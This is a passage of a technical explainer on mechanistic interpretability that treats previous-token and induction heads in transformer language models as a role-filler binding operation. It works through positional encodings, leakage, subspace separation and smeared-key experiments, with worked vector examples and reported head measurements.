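# Previous-token heads and induction heads as a binding operation

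## Background: attention heads, repeated sequences and binding

Transformer language models, the neural networks behind current chatbots, tend to continue a repeated sequence the way it went earlier in the same text. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If token B directly follows token A in the text and A later appears again, a trained model raises the probability of B. This helps with names in ordinary prose. Once a rare surname split into two tokens has appeared, the first token is a good sign that the second will follow.

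A model may have learned in training which pieces of a real name go together, but random tokens remove that help. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave a small two-layer model a string of tokens drawn uniformly at random from its vocabulary and repeated three times. Some second-layer attention heads still attended to the token just after the earlier copy of the current one. A stored table of common word pairs could not produce that result, so the rule has to work whatever A and B are.

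*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as any attention head that does two things on a repeated random sequence: it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output raises the score of the token it attends to (copying). This definition describes only the head's behaviour, and the mechanism is a separate finding. Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, by which they mean that later tokens in a text are easier to predict than earlier ones. Their evidence is causal in small attention-only models and mainly correlational in large models.

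### What an attention head computes

The model represents each token as a vector of d numbers. An embedding table supplies the starting vector at each position, and every layer adds its output to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. All processing happens in the layers, which read from the stream through a linear map (a matrix multiplication) and write to it by adding the result of another linear map. The stream's width d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative, so different layers can keep different information in different subspaces (sets of directions).

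Attention heads move information from one position to another. Elhage and colleagues split the work of a head into two parts, each with its own matrix. The query-key matrix W_QK determines where the head attends. For a current position i and an earlier (or the same) position j, with residual-stream vectors x_i and x_j, the head computes a score

score(i, j) = x_i^T W_QK x_j

and passes the scores for all available j through a softmax, a function that exponentiates them and divides by their total. The results are positive weights that sum to one. If one score leads by a wide margin, its position takes nearly all the weight. (Working models also divide the scores by a constant and rescale each vector before reading it, which changes nothing in the argument here.)

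The output-value matrix W_OV determines what the head copies. The head multiplies each x_j by W_OV, averages the results using the attention weights, and adds the average to the stream at position i. The two parts are separable in the sense that, with the attention weights held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads.

Both matrices are large but have low rank. Typical models in the study by Elhage and colleagues had twelve heads of 64 dimensions each and a residual stream of 12 × 64 = 768 dimensions. W_OV is the product of one matrix that maps 768 numbers down to 64 and another that maps the 64 back to 768, so its rank, the number of independent directions it can transmit, is at most 64. A single head can therefore copy only a 64-dimensional projection of the residual stream from one position to another. The same limit on rank applies to W_QK.

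The circuit that continues repeated sequences uses two such heads in different layers. In the text "A B ... A", a previous-token head in the earlier layer attends from B's position to A and adds a transformed copy of A to the stream at B's position. In the later layer, the induction head at the final position forms its query from the current token, A, and compares it with keys built from what the previous-token head wrote. The key at B's position contains A, so it scores highest. The induction head therefore attends to B, and its W_OV raises the output score of B. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the output of one head enters the keys of another. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) breaks the process into five computations: attending to the previous token, copying it, reading from the correct subspaces, matching, and copying to the output.

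A single layer would not be enough, because without an earlier head, the key at B's position depends only on B and perhaps on its place in the text, not on the token before it. This agrees with Elhage and colleagues' observation that induction heads appear only in models with at least two attention layers.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the two heads as sufficient in the small two-layer model, but the mechanism as more complex in models with more layers. Even in the small model, two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens, as Elhage and colleagues noted in a later correction to one of their diagrams. The two-head circuit explains verbatim copying. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), which reports experiments that disabled selected heads in large language models, distinguishes the token induction heads that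 matter for this kind of copying from concept induction heads, which matter when a task depends on word meaning.

### The binding problem

The previous-token head adds a *transformed* copy of A, and it is worth seeing what would go wrong with a plain one. Let the letters now stand for the tokens' vectors, each of length one, and suppose that W_OV left A unchanged. In the text "X A B ... A", the stream at B's position would then hold B + A. At the position of the first A it would hold A + X. An induction head with the query A, comparing by simple overlap, would score these two sums about equally, since each contains A once. Attention would split between B, the right continuation, and A itself, which is the wrong one. (The current position contains A as well and would take a further share.)

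Adding vectors loses their order. If a sentence's vector is the sum of its words' vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector, as *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) points out. Cognitive scientists have long discussed this as the binding problem, the question of how a network can represent which pieces of information belong together.

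The usual remedy starts by distinguishing roles from fillers. A role is a place in a structure, such as the subject of a sentence or "the token before". A filler is the content in that place, such as "cats" or the identity of token A. Binding combines a filler with its role in one vector, so that A-as-the-token-before differs from A-as-the-current-token. Bundling adds several vectors so that each remains detectable in the sum. (VSA researchers often call this "superposition".) Unbinding reverses binding, either to recover the filler of a given role or to test whether a particular filler is there. When the vector under test is a bundle, its other members leave a residue in the result, called cross-talk.

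McCoy and colleagues approximated the internal vectors of seven language models with an explicit formula built from role vectors and filler vectors, and found role-filler structure in all of them. When they moved "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's adjective inside a model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if it had received "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". A model could avoid binding by giving every pair of role and filler its own unrelated vector, but they think this unlikely because the number of vectors would become very large. Their results support the general idea that trained networks bind, but do not show which heads do the binding or by what operation.

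*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) proposes that the induction circuit stores A in a dedicated "previous token" subspace at B's position. It compares this subspace to a variable in a computer program, because one head sets its value and a later head looks it up. In the terms above, the subspace marks the role and the token is the filler.

### Permutation binding and nearly orthogonal vectors

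Vector-symbolic architectures (VSAs) are a family of schemes that bind and bundle using ordinary vector arithmetic. They descend from Paul Smolensky's 1990 tensor products, which bind two vectors of n numbers into a table of n² numbers and so grow quickly as structures nest. Tony Plate in the early 1990s, Pentti Kanerva in the mid-1990s and Ross Gayler in 1998 each found ways to bind vectors without increasing their size. Gayler later named the family in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*.

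All these schemes rely on a fact about random vectors in many dimensions, which is that they are nearly orthogonal. Overlap here means the dot product: multiply two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. Draw each coordinate of u and v independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, as Plate's scheme does. Both vectors then have length close to 1, and

u · v = u_1 v_1 + u_2 v_2 + ... + u_d v_d.

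Each of the d products is as likely to be negative as positive, and has variance 1/d². Their sum has variance d × 1/d² = 1/d, so the typical size of the overlap is 1/√d, which is 0.125 for 64 dimensions, 0.036 for 768 and 0.01 for 10,000. The overlap of a vector with itself is about 1.

A space of d dimensions has only d exactly orthogonal directions. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) explains that the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with d. This is why a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens can fit into 768 dimensions. The fit is imperfect, because for any one random vector, the closest of 50,000 others would overlap with it by roughly 0.15, several times the typical overlap.

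Permutation binding marks a role by applying a fixed reordering, ρ, to a vector's coordinates. A common choice is a cyclic shift, which turns (5, 2, 7, 1) into (1, 5, 2, 7). Shifting back restores the original vector. Applying ρ to two vectors preserves their overlap, so ρA · ρB = A · B. But if A is a random high-dimensional vector, ρA has almost no overlap with A, so it is in effect a new random vector.

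Repeated shifts can then stand for places in a sequence. The sequence A, B, C becomes the single vector

s = A + ρB + ρρC,

where ρρ means two shifts. To find out what stands in second place, undo one shift:

ρ⁻¹s = ρ⁻¹A + B + ρC.

The vector ρ⁻¹s contains B in its original form, plus two other vectors. Its overlap with B is therefore 1 plus two stray terms, called cross-talk, each typically of size 1/√d. In 768 dimensions these terms together come to about √(2/768), or 0.05, which is small next to 1. A is also in the sequence, but not in second place, so its overlap with ρ⁻¹s consists only of three stray terms, which together are typically about 0.06. The test therefore responds to the combination of token and place. Naming the token, rather than checking for a given one, takes a further clean-up step, which usually compares the noisy result with every known vector and picks the closest.

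The same device fixes the circuit that failed earlier. If one shift means "the token before", B's position holds B + ρA and the first A's position holds A + ρX. Once the shift is undone, A overlaps strongly with the vector at B's position and hardly at all with the one at the first A's position, so the two positions no longer tie.

A transformer has no built-in shift of this kind. On the binding reading, the previous-token head's W_OV does the marking instead, and the induction head's W_QK reads the mark. Binding by a matrix has a precedent among VSAs. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2025) applies the idea more broadly, interpreting attention in general as a soft form of binding and unbinding, with keys as roles and values as fillers. In the binding reading of the induction circuit, by contrast, the token's identity is the filler and sits in the *key*. The paper is a conceptual synthesis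 without measurements of its own, so it does not establish how well any particular pair of heads fits the description.

It remains unclear how closely the circuit matches permutation binding and how noisy it is. A permutation is fixed in advance and keeps every coordinate, while W_OV is learned and transmits at most as many directions as the head has dimensions. The noise estimate of 1/√d assumes random vectors, but trained vectors aren't random. Elhage and colleagues found token embeddings concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the available dimensions, which would make overlaps larger than the full width d suggests. However, training might also arrange the two matrices so that the unwanted overlaps shrink. Theory can only partly determine which effect is larger, and the rest requires measuring trained weights.

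## How a previous-token head picks out the position before

For every position i, a previous-token head has to give position i − 1 the highest score, whatever the tokens are. It can do this only if the vectors it compares carry some information about position. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, prove this with a text made of a start marker followed by the same token twice. Without positional information, the two copies have identical keys, so the head must weight them equally at the last position, and neither can get more than half of its attention. The proof covers a single head working alone. A head in a later layer might get some information about position from earlier layers, because those layers process a different stretch of preceding text at each position.

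### Absolute position vectors

GPT-2 and other older models add a vector p_t to the token's own vector e_t at position t, so the stream starts as x_t = e_t + p_t. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, give a query-key matrix that turns such vectors into a previous-token pattern. For a text of T positions it is

W_QK = p_2 p_1^T + p_3 p_2^T + ... + p_T p_(T−1)^T.

Each term is a d × d matrix that links one position to its predecessor. With p_i as the query and p_j as the key, the score is

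p_i^T W_QK p_j = Σ_t (p_i · p_t)(p_(t−1) · p_j).

If the position vectors have length one and are orthogonal, every term except the one with t = i is zero. The sum is then p_(i−1) · p_j, which is 1 when j = i − 1 and 0 otherwise. The token vectors have a negligible effect as long as they are nearly orthogonal to the position vectors, so the pattern is the same for any text.

If the previous position scores 1 and the others score 0, the softmax still gives it only about 1% of the weight among 256 positions. Multiplying the matrix by 10 raises that to almost 99%, and Bietti and colleagues note that such rescaling sharpens the pattern. Random position vectors are only nearly orthogonal, and the same factor also multiplies the overlaps between them, so those overlaps must be well below 1 before rescaling.

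To see whether training finds such a matrix, they trained a simplified two-layer transformer on sequences of 256 characters. In each sequence, certain trigger characters always had the same successor, which was chosen anew for that sequence. The first layer learned to link positions to their predecessors, but it learned the links for the first 64 positions much faster than the later ones. They think this is probably because the model only needs to mark the first appearance of each trigger, which usually comes early. Since the position vectors are unrelated, learning the link at position 20 doesn't help the model learn the one at position 200.

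The sum also has too high a rank for an ordinary head. It needs one independent direction for each pair of neighbours, but a head in GPT-2 small has only 64 dimensions for a text of up to 1,024 tokens. The simplified model avoids this problem by using a full d × d matrix. A real head needs position vectors regular enough that one low-rank matrix works at every position. The sinusoidal vectors of the original transformer have this property. They consist of pairs of coordinates (cos gt, sin gt), each with its own fixed frequency g, and moving forward by one position rotates each pair by the angle g. If W_QK applies this rotation, it maps every p_(t−1) to p_t. Each pair then contributes cos(g(i − j − 1)) to the score, so the score peaks at j = i − 1.

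### Rotary encoding

Many newer models, including the Llama 3 and Gemma families, use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys instead of adding position vectors to the stream. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and, at position i, turns each pair through an angle i × g, where g is that pair's angle per position. In the standard version, g ranges from 1 radian for the fastest pair to about 1/10,000 of a radian for the slowest.

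Suppose that before any rotation, one pair of the key is at an angle θ to the matching pair of the query. After rotation, this pair adds

|q| |k| cos(θ + (j − i)g)

to the score. Only the distance between the positions matters, not their absolute values. If the head sets θ = g, it gives every key a head start of one step, and the cosine reaches its maximum at j = i − 1. Barbero and colleagues build their previous-token head this way. Every query is the same vector, every key is that vector turned by one step, and the token's identity plays no part. They prove that for texts up to any fixed length, the weight on the previous position comes as close to 1 as desired if the vectors are long enough.

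A single frequency would need very long vectors, though, because some other positions score almost as high as the target. At 1 radian per position, the current position and the position two back each score cos 1, or 0.54 of the maximum. Six positions beyond the target, the pair has almost completed a full turn and scores 0.96, and at 44 positions beyond it scores 0.9998. Gemma 7B, a Google model, has 128 such pairs per head, and the second-fastest turns by about 0.93 radians per position. At 44 positions beyond the target, that pair points almost the opposite way and contributes −0.99 of its maximum. Several fast pairs together can therefore rule out positions that a single pair would score almost as high as the target. The slow pairs hardly help, because they give neighbouring positions almost the same score.

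Barbero and colleagues found that most heads in Gemma 7B rely mainly on slow pairs, but two heads in the first layer stood out for their use of fast ones. One attends to the current position and the other, head 8, to the previous position. On a short text, head 8 gave the previous position scores between 13.7 and 35.3, and the current position scores between −1.5 and 5.2. The smallest gap between the two scores for any one token was about 10.6, which gives the previous position some 40,000 times the weight of the current one.

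Barbero and colleagues call the trained construction strikingly similar to the one in their proof, but head 8 matches it less closely than that suggests. Its scores were only 18 to 45% of what perfectly aligned queries and keys of the same lengths would have produced, which was between 55 and 102. The head that attends to its own position reached roughly 70 to 80%. They expected a difference because a head that attends one position back also has to learn the rotation. Partial alignment can still produce a sharp attention pattern because the softmax depends on the differences between scores.

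Another Gemma head uses both position and content. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. The pure previous-token head is therefore one end of a range, which also includes heads that copy the preceding token only when it is of a certain kind.

### The pattern as a shift matrix

The weights of a head form a matrix A, with one row for each position that attends and one column for each position it can attend to. If the columns of X are the token vectors, the head's output for the whole text is W_OV X A^T, as Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, write it. In an ideal previous-token head, each row of A has a single 1, just left of the diagonal. The first row is an exception, since the first position can attend only to itself.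 For a text of four tokens,

X A^T = [x_1, x_1, x_2, x_3].

A moves every vector one place to the right, so it is a shift matrix. The head then multiplies each vector by its output-value matrix, the write map R, so position i receives R x_(i−1).

The role "the token before" comes from which position the head attends to, not from a vector in the formula, and A would be the same for any other four tokens. Once the copy has arrived, the only sign of where it came from is that it has passed through R. Unlike the cyclic shift in permutation binding, A moves whole vectors between positions without reordering their coordinates.

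### Leakage

Softmax weights are never exactly 0 or 1. Suppose that position i gives weight a to the previous position and weight b to the one before that. By linearity, the head writes

R(a x_(i−1) + b x_(i−2)).

In the text "C A B", with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, B's position receives R(0.8A + 0.2C), so A and C both carry the mark for "the token before", with C's a quarter as strong as A's. A later head that reads the mark can tell them apart only by strength, which causes some of the matching errors discussed later. Bietti and colleagues note that a linear map acts on each term of a sum separately. R therefore cannot mark C differently for being further back.

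In general, the head writes R Σ_j α_ij x_j at position i, where α_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j. Weight on the current position marks B as its own predecessor. In the rotary construction, the current position gets exactly as much weight as the token two back, because the cosine falls off equally on both sides of its peak. Weight on the start marker is probably less harmful. If the amount is similar at every position, it adds nearly the same vector to each and does little to make one look more like a match than another.

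A second head that attends two positions back could give the token there its own mark, because each head has its own write map. Several heads that each attend to both positions can also distinguish the two tokens through their combined output. If head h gives weights a_h and b_h to the nearer and farther positions and has write map R_h, the nearer token arrives through Σ_h a_h R_h and the farther one through Σ_h b_h R_h. These sums are different maps unless the ratio b_h/a_h is the same for every head, so the two tokens are guaranteed to share a mark only when there is a single head.

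### Scores in trained models

A head's previous-token score is usually the average attention weight it gives to the preceding position. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured this score in GPT-2 small on 128 sequences, each consisting of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again. In the head names below, the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

| Head in GPT-2 small | Average weight on the previous position |
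|---|---|
| 4.11 | 0.988 |
| 3.7 | 0.533 |
| 6.8 | 0.490 |
| 2.2 | 0.485 |
| 5.6 | 0.422 |
| 2.9 | 0.362 |

Head 4.11 is close to a pure shift, with an average leakage of 1.2%, and no other head in the model is nearly as close. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), an earlier study of GPT-2 small, classed 2.2, 2.9 and 4.11 as previous-token heads, but 2.2 and 2.9 put more than half their weight on positions other than the previous one in this test, so the shift matrix describes them much less well. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) provides separate evidence for 4.11. It broke the outputs of attention layers into features and identified 4.11 as a previous-token head from all the features it examined for that head.

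Head 2.2 could average 0.485 by giving about half its weight to the previous token everywhere, which would write a weak copy at every position. Or it could give the previous token nearly all its weight at some positions and almost none at others, which would write a strong copy at only some of them. The average also doesn't show where the remaining weight goes, so it doesn't give the value of b in the leakage formula.

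*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) measured the same average on natural sentences rather than random tokens, using open research models from the Pythia family with 14 to 410 million parameters. Heads behaved very consistently from one story to another, as expected if they attend mainly by position.

For larger models, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports selectivity ratios for previous-token attention. With a threshold of 100, it counts eight previous-token heads in Pythia 1B, nine in OLMo 1B and eight in OLMoE 1B-7B, about two to four times the number of induction heads it finds. Lowering the threshold to 50 raises the counts to 13, 11 and 12, so the count depends considerably on the threshold. The strongest head in Pythia 1B has a ratio of about 98 million, against about 10,000 for the strongest in OLMo 1B. These ratios are not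 shares of attention, so they cannot be compared with the 0.988 of head 4.11. Most of the heads are in early layers, but the strongest one in OLMo 1B is in layer 11, where it can supply keys only to induction heads in later layers.

Individual heads may be the wrong unit for studying previous-token attention. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into rank-one pieces. The pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, and they traced previous-token attention, among other behaviours, across heads. A single head's score can therefore understate how well the whole layer supplies the previous token.

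### Convolutions and token shifts

A model can also get the offset from its architecture, with no attention pattern to learn. A short causal convolution replaces each vector with a fixed combination of itself and its recent predecessors:

y_i = C_0 x_i + C_1 x_(i−1) + C_2 x_(i−2) + ...

Training sets the matrices C_0, C_1 and so on, which are usually diagonal, so each coordinate has its own weights. Mamba, a language-model architecture built without attention, includes a convolution of this kind over four positions. Such a convolution has no softmax, so it has no leakage in the earlier sense. The token two back has its own matrix, C_2, so it can have its own mark. But the convolution reaches back only a few positions and uses the same weights for every text, so it could not reproduce the apostrophe head on its own.

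A token shift, the two-position version, computes the key at position i from (1 − m)x_i + m x_(i−1), with m between 0 and 1. An attention layer with such keys can find the continuation of a repeated sequence without an earlier previous-token head, because the key at B already includes information from A, the token before it.

How well this works depends on m. If m is the same for all coordinates, both tokens enter the key through the same map, and the binding problem returns. In the text "A B ... A", the query A matches B's position with strength m and the first A's position with strength 1 − m, so the two positions tie at m = 1/2. At m = 1 the key contains only the preceding token, so the problem disappears. The recurrent language model RWKV uses a separate m for each coordinate, so some coordinates can carry mostly the current token and others mostly the preceding one, which keeps the two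 distinguishable within a single vector.

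## How the token is written into a separate subspace

When a previous-token head at position i has attended to position i − 1, it adds the write map's output to the stream. Later layers then read the sum

s_i = x_i + R x_(i−1) + other content.

Here x_i is the stream at position i before the head's layer. In the first layer, it is the current token's vector, plus a position vector in models like GPT-2. The term R x_(i−1) is the copy of the previous token. The head reads x_(i−1) from before its own layer, so in the text "C A B" it writes RA at B's position, without the copy of C that it writes at A's position in the same step. R is linear, so if x_(i−1) also contains a position vector or the output of earlier layers, R acts on those too, and the result is not purely a copy of the token.

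The other content includes what other heads write, what the feed-forward layers add (these process each position on its own), and any leakage from positions further back. The equation also assumes that all attention goes to the previous position.

This simplification adds little prediction error in some small models. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a test on two-layer attention-only transformers in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. He and his co-workers replaced the previous-token head's attention pattern with one that attends only to the previous token. This recovered 99% of the difference in prediction error between removing the head and leaving it intact.

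A model may also have several previous-token heads. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* identifies three in the first layer of its small model, which connect many-to-many with the second-layer induction heads. In this case, R in the equation stands for the weighted sum, given earlier, of the previous-token heads' write maps.

### An example in six coordinates

Suppose the stream has six coordinates and the three tokens use the first three:

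A = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
B = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0)
C = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0)

Suppose R moves the first three coordinates into the last three and discards the last three's old contents. Then RA = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0), RB = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) and RC = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The table gives the vector at the second position of several two-token texts, first with the identity matrix as R (a plain copy) and then with this R.

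| Text | Second position, R = identity | Second position, R moves the content |
|---|---|---|
| A B | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0) |
| B A | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| A C | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) |
| A A | (2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) |

The plain copy loses the order of A and B, as in the earlier binding example. If R moves the copied content into a separate subspace, "A B" gives B + RA and "B A" gives A + RB. The fourth coordinate is then 1 whenever the previous token is A, regardless of the current token, so a later head can detect "preceded by A" by reading only that coordinate.

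The first position of a text has no previous token, so it can attend only to itself. If the text begins with A, that position holds A + RA, exactly as if another A had come before it. A later head that matches positions preceded by A would falsely match this one. A start marker, such as the one Gemma uses, prevents this for ordinary tokens because the marker takes the first position and is recorded as its own predecessor.

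### What "separate" can mean

Descriptions of the circuit often mention a subspace without defining how separate it is. Scherlis wrote that the previous-token head copies information "to a new subspace". The diagram in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* shows the two items side by side at one position, and its caption describes them only as "perhaps in different subspaces". At least three arrangements fit these descriptions.

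The strictest arrangement is a set of slots, where token vectors use one group of dimensions, copies use another, and the two groups are exactly orthogonal. The six-coordinate example works this way, but slots don't have to line up with coordinates, since rotating the whole space leaves every overlap unchanged. A later head can read the copy's slot without picking up any of the current token, but nothing else can use those dimensions.

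A stream of 768 dimensions could reserve a separate 64 for each of a few heads, but not for every head, because twelve heads of 64 dimensions would take up all 768 and leave no room for the tokens. In the larger models that Olsson and colleagues studied, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, the number of heads per layer times the dimensions per head also equals the width of the stream. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024), which builds a toy induction head by hand, concludes that a fair number of heads in such a layer must interact with heads in the layer before, provided each head writes more than a negligible amount.

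Copies and token vectors can both spread over all 768 coordinates, and each set can even span the whole residual stream, as long as any one copy barely overlaps with any one token vector. In that case there is, strictly speaking, no separate subspace. The copy can still be distinguished because the sum at any position contains only a few of the many possible vectors, but the small overlaps between them accumulate as later layers add more.

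A head of limited rank usually separates its copies from the token vectors only partly. The copies all lie in the image of R, a subspace of at most 64 dimensions, but the token vectors also have components there. If B is a random vector of length one in 768 dimensions, on average 64/768, or a twelfth, of its squared length lies in a 64-dimensional subspace. That component has a length of about 0.29, and a head that reads the whole subspace receives it along with the copy of A. B's overlap with the single direction of RA is only about 0.036, because the component is spread over 64 dimensions.

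### Why a random matrix is enough

A model doesn't have to learn a special R to keep the copy apart from the current token. Let x and y be vectors of length one, and draw the entries of R independently with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The overlap of y with the copy of x is

y^T R x = Σ_ij y_i R_ij x_j.

Each term has mean 0, so the sum does too. Its variance is

Σ_ij y_i² x_j² / d = (Σ_i y_i²)(Σ_j x_j²) / d = 1/d,

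because both vectors have length one. The typical overlap is therefore 1/√d, as it is for two random vectors. Nothing in the calculation requires x and y to differ, so it also applies to the overlap of x with its own copy. In 768 dimensions, A and RA typically overlap by about 0.036.

Copying also preserves the vector's squared length on average. Each of the d coordinates of Rx has variance 1/d, so the squared length of Rx averages 1. Tokens whose vectors were nearly orthogonal before copying remain nearly orthogonal afterwards. A random R therefore gives each token a second vector that is almost unrelated to the first but just as easy to tell apart from other tokens' vectors.

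Bietti and colleagues call this "remapping" and prove the same bounds for random embeddings. They also relied on it in their simplified transformer. They froze the first layer's value and output matrices, which form the write map, at random values, and training still produced the induction circuit.

An untrained head would therefore provide separation by default, while training would have to produce a plain copy, with R close to the identity. A random R is enough for writing the token, but a later head still has to learn that particular R to relate RA to A. The calculation also assumes that the token vectors are independent of R, which stops being true once training adjusts them together.

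### How much of a token one head can copy

The random matrix above has full rank, but a real head compresses the token's vector to 64 numbers with one matrix and writes them back with a second. The compression loses at least 704 of the 768 dimensions, so two tokens whose vectors differ only in those dimensions get identical copies.

The six-coordinate example shows that such a loss can be harmless. Suppose that R may have a rank of only 2, one less than the number of tokens, and that it writes

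RA = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0)
RB = (0, 0, 0, −0.5, 0.87, 0)
RC = (0, 0, 0, −0.5, −0.87, 0).

The three copies lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each overlaps with itself by 1 and with the others by −0.5, so they are easy to tell apart. R loses the direction A + B + C, but all three tokens have the same component in that direction, so losing it removes nothing that distinguishes them.

With a large vocabulary, the head's low rank makes the possible previous tokens harder to tell apart, but it hardly affects the separation between the previous and current tokens. If both of the head's matrices are random and suitably scaled, the copy RA still overlaps with the current token by only about 0.036, because the second matrix spreads the 64 numbers over the whole stream. But the copies of two different tokens now overlap by about 1/√64, or 0.125, because each copy is determined by only 64 numbers. Among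 50,000 other tokens, the most similar copy would overlap with RA by about 0.5, compared with roughly 0.15 for the original vectors.

An overlap of 0.5 is still well below 1, and the circuit doesn't need a perfect copy of A. The induction head only has to score A's copy above the copies of other tokens in the text, which usually contains only a small part of the vocabulary. The requirement for B is stricter because the induction head must pass on enough of B to distinguish it from every other token the model could output.

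Wider models don't necessarily have wider heads. Among the larger models of Olsson and colleagues, a head can carry an eighth of the stream's dimensions in the smallest (64 of 512) but only a fortieth in the largest (128 of 5,120). The number of dimensions matters more than the share for telling copies apart. The random estimate gives a typical overlap of 0.088 between copies in 128 dimensions, whatever the width of the stream.

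Several previous-token heads together can copy more of the token than one head can. If three heads of 64 dimensions each read a different part of the token and write to different directions, the combined copy has up to 192 dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues report that previous-token behaviour in their four-layer model uses non-overlapping subspaces. By contrast, each of the three previous-token heads in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* was enough on its own to give at least one of the strongest induction heads better-than-chance accuracy, so much of what they copied was redundant. That model mostly had to tell apart 50 classes of images, a far easier task than distinguishing 50,000 tokens, so its redundancy is weak evidence about whether one head is enough for a language model.

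### A copy with the sign flipped

The current and previous token could also share exactly the same dimensions if the head subtracted the previous token instead of adding it. R would then be minus the identity, and B's position would hold B − A.

In the six-coordinate example, the second position of "A B" becomes (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and that of "B A" becomes (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0). These differ, although the last three coordinates are empty. The minus sign marks the role: a token with a positive sign is the current one, and a token with a negative sign came before. If the induction head's read map also reverses the sign, the query A scores

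−A · (B − A) = 1

at B's position. In the text "X A B ... Y A", the position of the first A holds A − X and scores −1, so the two positions are even further apart than they would be with separate slots.

The scheme would also let the circuit replace the current token with its successor in the prediction in one step. If the induction head copies B − A to the last position, the −A cancels the A already there and leaves B.

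In its pure form, however, the scheme produces a false match. The previous-token head also writes at the last position, so the query is A − Y, not A. Reversing the sign turns −Y into Y, which matches the position where Y is the current token. That position scores 1, the same as B's, so attention would split between them. Scaling the copy up or down doesn't help, since it changes both scores equally. With separate slots, the induction head can read the current token from the query and the previous token from the key, which avoids the false match.

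Repeated tokens cause another failure. In the text "A A", the second position holds A − A = 0, so both tokens are lost. With the separate map, that position holds A + RA, and both tokens remain readable.

The rank limit is also more serious here, because A must pass through two heads almost intact for the cancellation to work, whereas a separate copy only has to preserve enough of A for a match. A 64-dimensional head can subtract only a 64-dimensional part of A, and the induction head, with its own rank limit, can pass on only part of that, so most of A would remain at the last position.

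A trained model could still use sign flips in some dimensions and separate directions in others. The main weight test that Olsson and colleagues used for prefix matching would not reveal this. It looks for positive eigenvalues in the product of the write and read maps, which indicate that equal tokens score high. Two sign flips cancel in the product, so a subtracted copy can pass the test as easily as a separate one. Scherlis described the first map as copying information to a new subspace and the second as copying it back to the usual token embedding, which is evidence against a pure sign flip in the two-layer models he and his co-workers examined.

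### Smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues also tried an architecture that needs no write map. It supplies the previous token to the keys directly, so a single layer should be enough for an induction head.

In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at every position with the key before it:

key_j = w k_j + (1 − w) k_(j−1).

Here k_j is the ordinary key at position j, and w is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns separately. This is effectively the token shift described earlier, with w in place of 1 − m and one weight for all of a head's coordinates. The first position has no predecessor and keeps its ordinary key. They trained models with one and two layers, each 768 dimensions wide with 12 heads per layer, on about 10 billion tokens. For each model, they also trained an ordinary control model in the same way.

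The measure of in-context learning was the difference between the prediction error at the 500th token of a text and the error at the 50th. In ordinary models with two or more layers, this difference grows abruptly early in training, at about the time that induction heads form. The ordinary one-layer model never shows this change, but the one-layer model with smeared keys did. The two-layer model with smeared keys showed it earlier than its control.

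This supports the idea that access to the previous token was what one-layer models lacked. Olsson and colleagues rate the experiment as medium-strength evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning in small models, but as weak evidence that they do so in large ones, which may also rely on other mechanisms.

It is less clear whether the smeared heads bind anything, because using a single weight for all coordinates brings back the binding problem. Let the letters stand for key vectors of length one, and let w = 0.3. B's position in "A B" then has the key 0.7A + 0.3B, and a query for A scores 0.7 there. But a score of 0.3 could mean either that A is the current token or that the previous token was a different one whose key overlaps with A's by about 0.43. If A occurs twice in a row, the second A's key is A at full strength, which scores higher than B's position unless w is 0. An A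 at the start of the text has the same advantage, because the first key is left unmixed.

A head can avoid all of these problems except the last by learning a w close to 0, so that its keys contain little but the preceding token. An induction head loses very little by doing this because, as Olsson and colleagues point out, where it should attend hardly depends on the identity of the attended token. The head can still copy B, since the architecture mixes only the keys, not the values. Other heads can learn a w close to 1 and keep their ordinary keys.

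The one-layer model's success therefore doesn't require its heads to hold A and B together in one key. An ordinary transformer, however, computes keys and values from the same stream vector, so the vector at B's position must contain A for the match and B for the copy, and keep the two distinguishable.

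## How an induction head finds the match

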